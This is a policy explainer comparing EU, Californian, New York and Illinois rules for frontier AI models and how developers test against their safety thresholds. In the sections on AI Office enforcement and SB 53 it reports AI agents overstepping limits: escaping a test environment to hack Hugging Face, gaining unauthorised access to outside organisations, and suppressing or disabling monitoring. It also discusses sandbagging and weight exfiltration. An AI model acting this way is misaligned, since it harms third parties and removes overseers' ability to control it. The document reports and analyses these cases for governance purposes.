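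The company tests the model on 50 simulated hospital networks, each set up differently. With basic tools, the model breaks into 3 of them. The company then gives it better tools and more computing time, and it breaks into 6, or 12%. This second step is *elicitation*, which means bringing out everything the model can do. The Code requires signatories to at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant attackers, so the company should use the 12% figure.

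Finally, the company estimates the probability and severity of harm. Under the Code, it can express the estimate in numbers, as a single label such as "moderate", or as separate labels such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact. Even with a success rate from the simulations, the company would have to estimate how many criminals would try and how well real hospitals defend themselves.

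### What makes an evaluation good enough

The Code requires "high scientific and technical rigour" in evaluations, which it divides into three properties.

*Internal validity* means that results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting". The Code's examples of evidence for this include large enough samples, measures of statistical significance, and keeping test questions out of the training data. *External validity* means that results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Testing the model on 50 networks instead of one helps establish this, but if all 50 lack the security staff of a real hospital, the company should document the difference. *Reproducibility* means that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

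These requirements are more specific than those for high-risk systems, though they set no minimum sample size or confidence level. Evaluators must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise "the risk of model deception during model evaluations", including *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. They also need adequate access to the model, which may include its internal computations and a version without safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

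*Independent external evaluators* must also test the model. They must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and must be free to reach their own conclusions. The provider chooses the evaluators but must explain its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

A provider can do without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when it fails to find qualified ones despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the provider must know of no other difference likely to increase the risk materially.

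The second exception makes sense for dangerous capabilities, because a model that is no more capable in chemistry than its predecessor is unlikely to help much more with a weapon. It works less well for behaviour, because the required benchmarks measure capabilities. For *propensities*, the Code's word for a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways, the provider only has to be unaware of any relevant difference. A retrained model could score the same as before but be more likely to deceive its users, and a provider that had not checked for this could still use the exception.

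### Acceptance criteria and the safety margin

The company must now decide whether a 12% success rate is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable *risk tiers* based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. Suppose its framework sets the next tier for cyberattacks at a 20% success rate against the simulated hospitals and requires stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it.

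When the company compares 12% with 20%, it has to include a *safety margin* to cover later improvements in the model, errors in the assessment, and safeguards that users might get around. The Code requires this margin to be "appropriate" but does not specify its size. A margin of a quarter would lower the limit to 15%, and the model would stay below it, but a margin of a half would lower the limit to 10%, and the model would exceed it. The 95% upper confidence bound for 6 successes in 50 is about 22%, which is above the tier even without a margin.

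If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it must not proceed as planned. It can withhold the model or restrict access, add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. For example, it might block requests for help attacking networks and offer the full model only to vetted security firms. The commitment covers developing and using the model as well as selling it, so a signatory should not keep running a model internally if it judges the risk unacceptable.

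### The Model Report

The company explains its decision in a *Safety and Security Model Report* to the AI Office. The report must justify in detail, including the safety margins, why the systemic risks are acceptable. It must also describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, the justification might depend on the model having no access to specialised hacking tools. The report is closer to a safety case than the technical file for a high-risk system is, because the technical file doesn't need an argument connecting its evidence to a conclusion.

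The report also includes the evaluation results, any available reports from external evaluators, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The samples can show that a model failed only because a tool was broken. If this happened in one run in ten, five random runs would have about a 41% chance of including at least one such failure.

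A signatory must give the AI Office the full report by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and receives an interim version. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale, so customers may be using the model before an official has read the argument that it is safe. By contrast, the FDA authorised IDx-DR before clinics could buy it. The signatory must normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, and the public may see only a summary.

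Commitment 8 of the Code covers who at the company decides that a margin of a quarter is enough, and who checks them. It divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. To satisfy the commitment, a company can, among other things, give oversight to a board committee and monitoring to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products.

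The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses how to interpret this commitment. It compares the provisions with best practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers a detailed checklist for allocating the four roles. A completed checklist is process evidence. It can show that the chief risk officer had no product to sell, which makes a careless decision less likely, but not that 15% was the right limit.

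### Loss of control and the model's propensities

The Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, power-seeking, and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

An appendix lists ten kinds of propensity that signatories must consider as possible sources of risk. Several are close to what this reference calls alignment:

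- "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values"
- a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, such as deceiving people
- "lawlessness", meaning that the model acts without reasonable regard for the law or other people's protected interests
- harmful resistance to goal modification, or power-seeking
- "colluding" with other AI systems.

The Code's other potential sources of risk include discriminatory bias, a tendency to make things up, and a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated.

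But considering misalignment is much less demanding than showing that a model is aligned. Providers must base risk tiers on capabilities and "may additionally incorporate" propensities. The company could define its tier for loss of control as the ability to copy the model's own weights to an outside server without triggering an alarm. If its testers instruct the model to try this 60 times and it fails every time, the upper bound on its success rate is about 5%. The company could then judge the risk acceptable because the model lacks this ability, without establishing whether it would try to escape if it could.

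That argument assumes that the model performed as well as it could, so it depends partly on the model's propensities, even though it seems not to. A model that tends to hide its abilities could fail all 60 attempts even if it were able to succeed, so the Code's rule on sandbagging is especially important here. The argument also can't be used once models are capable enough to succeed. The company would then have to rely on safeguards or on evidence about what the model tends to do, and the Code sets no acceptable level for any of the ten propensities.

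The Model Report must also specify how the provider intends the model to behave, including which principles it should follow and how it should prioritise them. Readers can compare the model's actual behaviour with this description, but the Code doesn't explicitly require the provider to report how often the model departs from those principles.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a secure tool for whistleblowers, a lead scientific adviser for model testing, and support from a panel of 60 independent experts. Whistleblowers could be especially useful for checking Model Reports, since an employee may know about a test that the company left out of its report.

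Three articles of the Act give the AI Office progressively stronger powers. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, either when that information is insufficient to judge compliance or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the expert panel. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets it require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. ComplianceHub, a compliance website, lists refusing access for an evaluation as one of the grounds for a fine.

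Article 92 matters most for the quality of the evidence, because it lets someone other than the provider choose the test. For example, the AI Office could build its own hospital networks to test models on, including some with security staff. In the months before these powers took effect, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, as promising to obtain access to Mythos "if needed" once enforcement started.

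The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

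Two incidents from that summer soon became the focus. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

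By November the Commission had sent both companies more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month. These reports describe written questions and answers, not a test of either model under Article 92.

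Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, as Constantin notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese technology site, points out that the escaped OpenAI model was still in internal testing. If the Act does not cover such models, a provider must supply extensive evidence about a model it sells but perhaps very little about a more powerful one that it keeps for itself. Signatories to the Code commit to assessing risks during development, but the Code is voluntary and does not bind companies that haven't signed it.

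### Self-set limits and the lack of a better yardstick

In the hospital example, the company chose the test, the 20% tier and the size of the margin, and then decided that its own model had passed. In November 2026, three civil society groups, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others objected in an open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results, as Uuk summarises.

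The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had no key performance indicators, and its chairs warned readers not to expect any in the final version. There are good reasons to be cautious about such indicators. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is based on decades of accident data, but nobody has comparable data on loss of control. A score that seemed alarming in 2025 might be routine a year later, and providers could train their models to do well on any test named in the Code. CSET considers the Code's safety and security chapter far more demanding than current industry practice, so a provider that follows it properly would produce much more evidence than before.

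These are convincing reasons not to write a single maximum probability of catastrophe into the Code, but they are much weaker objections to minimum rules for how providers apply their own limits, like those suggested earlier for harmonised standards. Under a rule that the upper confidence bound must stay below the tier, for example, the company would have to treat its model as having reached 20% or test it on more networks. The AI Office could also expect providers to justify any margin smaller than a stated size.

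The AI Office can also compare providers, because it receives the full Model Reports of all signatories. It would notice if one company set its tier for cyberattacks at 60% while its competitors used 20%. Comparison would not expose a limit that the whole industry had set too high. The Code's definition of "best practice" has the same drawback, because it refers to what providers themselves accept as best. The Code also has a stricter term, "state of the art", but someone outside the companies still has to be able to tell it apart from best practice.

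That takes people and computing power. The drafting chairs supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, within a total of 200 for the whole Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter. The report found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

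## US frontier AI laws: publishing a safety framework and keeping to it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it, whereas signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary. The state doesn't approve the framework or set any limits in it, but it can seek a fine if a developer fails to follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

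Requiring developers to publish a safety framework and keep to it spares legislators from deciding how much risk is acceptable. It also makes a company's promises binding, whereas a company can normally withdraw a voluntary commitment at any time.

### Who is covered, and for which risks

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its text (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each release. Only *large* frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, need a framework, and only they face the act's fines. A start-up with a very capable model but little revenue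 could therefore operate without a framework.

The framework has to deal with *catastrophic risk*, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
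- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition does not cover a hiring model that wrongly rejects a million people or a chatbot that harms its users one at a time.

### What the developer must publish

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the security of its model weights. The developer chooses the thresholds. The requirement to describe an approach is also easy to meet, since a company that wrote "we consult outside experts where we consider it useful" would have described its approach to outside assessment.

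California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't have to include sample sizes, confidence bounds or test logs. Under the EU's Code, developers provide much more detail, but mainly to the AI Office rather than the public. SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. They must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check what they removed.

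SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, which the EU AI Act may not cover. The framework must explain how the developer manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of those risks. A developer that has made no assessment has nothing to send, though it might be breaking its own framework.

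### Incidents and misleading statements

Developers have 15 days to report a *critical safety incident* to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The definition of such an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it injures or kills someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but by then more than 50 people may have died. The only incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, and this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

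The OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 therefore didn't trigger the law, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake.

The act also bans developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their framework. Neither ban applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

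Suppose a company reports that its model could not break into any simulated hospital network, but the model failed only because a testing tool was broken. The exception would probably protect the company if it had made the usual checks and missed the fault, but it could hardly call its statement reasonable if an engineer had reported the fault a week earlier. Whether a false statement is lawful can depend on what the company knew, so a court would need internal messages and test records as well as the model's results.

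Fines under SB 53 go up to $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for them. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with up to 3% under the EU AI Act. SB 53 also does not let California block a release or recall a model.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same ten topics.

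| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| The framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each topic | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
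| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's original version set maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, which an amendment lowered, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write further rules and consider additional reporting requirements. For example, the office could specify how much detail the phrase "in detail" requires.

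### What the Illinois auditor certifies

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor judges compliance, not whether the model is safe. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit report to state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 of the act, including the duty to follow its own framework. The report must also explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.

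If a company had promised to test its model on 50 simulated hospital networks and to add safeguards if the model's success rate reached 20%, the auditor would check that the company ran the test and added the safeguards if required. The auditor would not have to decide whether 20% was a sensible limit or whether the simulated networks resembled those of real hospitals.

Section 10 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could lead an auditor to look more closely at the model itself. If the company has published a claim that its model poses little risk of a cyberattack, the auditor can hardly confirm compliance without asking what evidence supports the claim. A company that publishes only cautious, general statements would give the auditor much less to examine.

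Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, though the company may restrict note-taking or make them read on its premises. The act doesn't mention letting them run the model. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, and in the Gujarat experiment auditors reported much more truthfully once the plants no longer chose or paid them.

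Readers may also take "audited" to mean more than it does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of assurance levels to standardise what different audits can establish. Illinois has no such scale, but it requires the published report to describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed. That should at least show whether the auditor examined more than documents.

### What SB 1047 would have added

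California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have required them to be able to shut the model down completely and, from 2026, to have an annual outside audit.

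The audit in SB 1047 was also a compliance check, worded much like the one Illinois later adopted. But the bill prohibited unreasonably risky releases, so checking compliance would have required the auditor to consider how dangerous the model was.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that SB 53 kept the earlier bill's concern with catastrophic risk but "dropped the teeth". SB 53 did drop the shutdown requirement and the outside check, but it has civil penalties, which they also list as lost. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry.

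Newsom objected to SB 1047 mainly because it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, which could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also selects models by computing power. SB 1047's evidence requirement was also weak because "unreasonable" is as open to interpretation as the EU AI Act's "acceptable". Developers would have judged first what was unreasonable, and a court might have reviewed their judgment only after something went wrong.

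### What evidence would prove a violation?

A public allegation from February 2026 shows what the Attorney General would have to prove under SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The framework called for special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, in models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had classified the model as high risk in cybersecurity but, according to the Midas Project, appeared to have released it without the safeguards.

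OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it did not think this model had that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

To win a case like this, the Attorney General would need the version of the framework in force on the release date, and proof that the model met the condition for extra safeguards and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI's classification of the model would supply part of this. The harder part is establishing what the condition meant, which testing the model cannot do. Better evidence would be earlier drafts of the framework, messages showing how staff understood the rule, or records of how they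 had applied it to previous models. A clarification issued with the model is weak evidence of what the framework meant before, and if a court accepted it, developers could reinterpret their frameworks with every release.

The Attorney General might also allege that OpenAI misled the public about its compliance. Ambiguity would help OpenAI here too, because OpenAI could argue that it had adopted a reasonable reading in good faith.

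Outsiders rarely have the internal records that such a case needs. The Attorney General can demand them by subpoena, and the California Department of Justice announced one to OpenAI in September 2026 (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Employees are another source, and SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff responsible for managing these risks who report a violation or a serious danger. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to, for example, a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Most other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

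In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, calling the company a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, which goes well beyond a $1 million fine. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

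Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI, which disclosed in October that agents it used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. That behavior comes closer than the hack to an incident SB 53 requires developers to report. To prove a failure to report it, Bonta would have to show that the agents used deception outside a test meant to provoke it, that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and that OpenAI missed the 15-day reporting deadline. The public can't check whether OpenAI met the deadline, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

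### Federal testing without a public pass mark

The federal government has no equivalent framework law, but since June 2026 it has intervened directly in releases. An executive order that month called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not create a licensing requirement.

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for wider use. Three days later, it suspended access to both after the government intervened on national security grounds, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The Commerce Department had used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Access resumed on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the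 Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Outsiders know who decides in the federal system, but not what evidence developers must provide or how much is enough. The government has not published its tests or pass marks, and in early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Developers therefore can't know in advance which results would keep a model on the market, and the public can't tell whether a released model passed a hard test, passed an easy one or took none.

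Some secrecy is reasonable, because published questions about biological weapons could help attackers, and developers could train their models to answer them well. But the government could keep the questions private, as NIST does in its new evaluation programme, and still publish the subjects it tests, the number of attempts and the limit.

Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that President Trump has ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and identifies New York's and California's as possible targets. If the challenges succeeded and no federal law replaced the state ones, the public would lose the frameworks and reports and could not see any testing developers still did.

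### Is a vague framework too easy to keep?

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend California's approach as a response to uncertainty. Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, serious harm may come first. SB 53 lets the companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safeguards, and the disclosures it requires give legislators evidence for later rules. It also took effect quickly, three months after Newsom signed it, while the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems partly because the technical standards were late.

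The weakness of these laws is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less in its safety framework. Suppose its model breaks into 6 of 50 simulated hospital networks, as in the earlier example, and the company releases it without further safeguards. The company faces less legal risk if its framework didn't promise safeguards for such a result.

| What the framework promises | How the result compares | Has the company broken its framework? |
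|---|---|---|
| Extra safeguards if the 95% upper bound on the success rate exceeds 20% | The bound is about 22% | Yes |
| Extra safeguards if the observed success rate reaches 20% | The rate is 12% | No |
| Safeguards "appropriate to the risk" | There is no figure to compare | Very hard to prove |

The model is equally dangerous in all three cases, but only the company that made the most careful promise is clearly liable. A lawyer who only wanted to avoid fines would recommend the third version.

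Companies can also change their frameworks. SB 53 gives them 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. A company whose model exceeded a limit on 1 March could raise the limit the next day, release the model on 3 March and publish the change at the end of the month. The Attorney General might argue that the old limit still applied until the change was published, but the act doesn't settle the point.

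Publication does put some pressure on companies to be specific, because researchers, customers and journalists can compare frameworks and question the vaguer ones. The EU's Code may also help, since it requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers. If a company used the same framework in both places and published the tiers, California could enforce those limits even though its own law doesn't set them.

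A state could make its rules more specific without setting a maximum risk. It could require developers to word each threshold so that an outsider with the test results could tell whether a model had reached it, and to publish any loosening before releasing a model that depends on it. OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, argued in August 2026 that the law should go further. An expert told Fortune (2026) that going further might also hinder competitors. That would be a serious objection to expensive new testing duties for everyone, but a much weaker one to clearer wording, because only companies with more than $500 million in revenue have to write a framework.

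## Company safety commitments and the evidence behind them

The safety frameworks that California, New York and Illinois now regulate began as voluntary documents. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, other developers promised to write their own.

### What companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai among them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more companies joined later.

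AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* groups the companies' promises under three outcomes: managing risk, being accountable for it and being open about it. Under the first, each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It also agreed to explain how it chose them and to assess whether a model had crossed or was close to crossing one. In the extreme case, a company that could not keep the risk below its threshold would not develop or deploy the model at all.

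The commitments do not define "adequately" or require any particular test. Companies consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", and they may withhold commercially sensitive information from the public. A company could therefore meet the commitments with a lenient threshold, as it could under California's SB 53.

### How three developers define a threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define thresholds mainly by what a model could help someone do. The table compares the rules for biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

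| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Lower: significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. Higher: significant help with novel weapons, for example for a team with expert backing | "High": meaningful help with known threats for novices. "Critical": enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
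| Evidence that a model is below it | Tests and expert judgement, set out in reports on each model | A "capabilities report", based on automated tests and deeper studies where necessary | "Early warning" tests, with an alert level below the threshold |
| Evidence that safeguards suffice | A "risk report" that weighs capabilities, threats and safeguards together | A "safeguards report" | A safety case |
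| Who decides | The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal group; a board committee can overrule them | Internal governance bodies |

The words "significant", "meaningful" and "severe" are as open to judgement as "appropriate" is in the EU AI Act, and company insiders make that judgement. None of the three biology thresholds includes a number that an outsider could compare with a test result.

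The frameworks also need a baseline, because help from a model matters only in comparison with what people could do without it. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. If it compared each model with the previous one, small increases in help could add up to a large one without any model crossing the threshold.

When the evidence is unclear, a company can treat the threshold as crossed. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did it for ChatGPT agent two months later. Both turned on stronger biological safeguards without establishing that their models needed them. This is a sensible default, but the question then becomes whether the safeguards work. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its *classifiers*, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. The gap lasted eleven months before the company noticed it, according to a security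 blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Any claim during those months that the safeguards were sufficient relied partly on a classifier that covered less than Anthropic thought.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Under Anthropic's original policy, missing evidence could lead to a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would stop development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic removed that unilateral commitment. Its policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix on competitors still provides for a delay, but only if Anthropic has a significant lead and considers the catastrophic risk significant.

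Suppose a new model passes biology tests that Anthropic had hoped it would fail, and tests of the safeguards are inconclusive. Anthropic would have had to stop under its 2023 policy, but the 2026 policy requires it to publish a report that describes the uncertainty and estimates the overall risk, after which it may decide to continue.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it argued that the science of evaluation was too immature to settle such questions. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones could set the pace of development.

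Both arguments have some force. A pause that other developers ignore might reduce risk very little, and a rule that stops work whenever tests are ambiguous would now apply almost all the time. But the old promise mattered most when tests were ambiguous, since a company hardly needs a rule to stop it from releasing an obviously dangerous model. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which did not depend on what competitors did.

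In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces an exchange about the change. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed it among Anthropic's failings. He also listed a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he called weaker and said had no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. Because state laws create an incentive to promise less, one would expect a company to write a separate, weaker compliance document.

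### The biology threshold and Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biology threshold, which is significantly helping capable people make something new. This was the open question because Anthropic already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which is helping a novice follow a known method.

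No one can ethically test this threshold directly, so Anthropic uses indirect tests to infer what a hostile team could achieve. In *expert red-teaming*, specialists question a model at length and judge whether its ideas would help a serious project. In *uplift trials*, biologists write laboratory protocols with a model's help, and graders look for mistakes that would make the protocols fail. Models also work through problems in computational biology.

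Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. A calculation shows how one could happen. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step project right 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes all ten steps about 3% of the time. If it instead gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes all ten about 35% of the time. Tests of single steps would show a moderate improvement even though the model had become about twelve times as likely to finish the project.

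Testing whole projects would reveal the difference, but only once a model with that ability existed. To get an earlier warning, a developer would have to set its alert level well below the threshold and test partly trained models. It would also have to know how test scores relate to success in the whole project, which nobody can measure directly.

The threshold has also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated definition for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Readers therefore cannot directly compare a November finding that a model is below the threshold with a finding from February unless they know how the earlier models would have fared under the new definition.

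### What a randomised trial could detect

The strongest design for measuring whether a model helps people is a randomised trial in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports one such trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for tasks modelled on the laboratory work of producing a virus. They registered their plan, including the measure of success, in advance.

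The share of people who completed the core tasks did not differ significantly between the AI group (5.2%) and the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but not significantly. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing outside the body), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair because it should spread differences in talent or diligence across both groups. The trial also measures hands-on performance, which a written test cannot. But so few participants finished the core tasks that the trial could reliably detect only a large effect. With about 76 people in each group, a standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to about 23%. If the models had doubled the success rate to 13%, the trial would have had only about a one in four chance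 of detecting it. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore compatible with an effect that a security agency would care about.

Pooling the five tasks gives a somewhat better estimate. Hong and colleagues calculated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is consistent with AI help reducing success, having no effect or more than doubling it.

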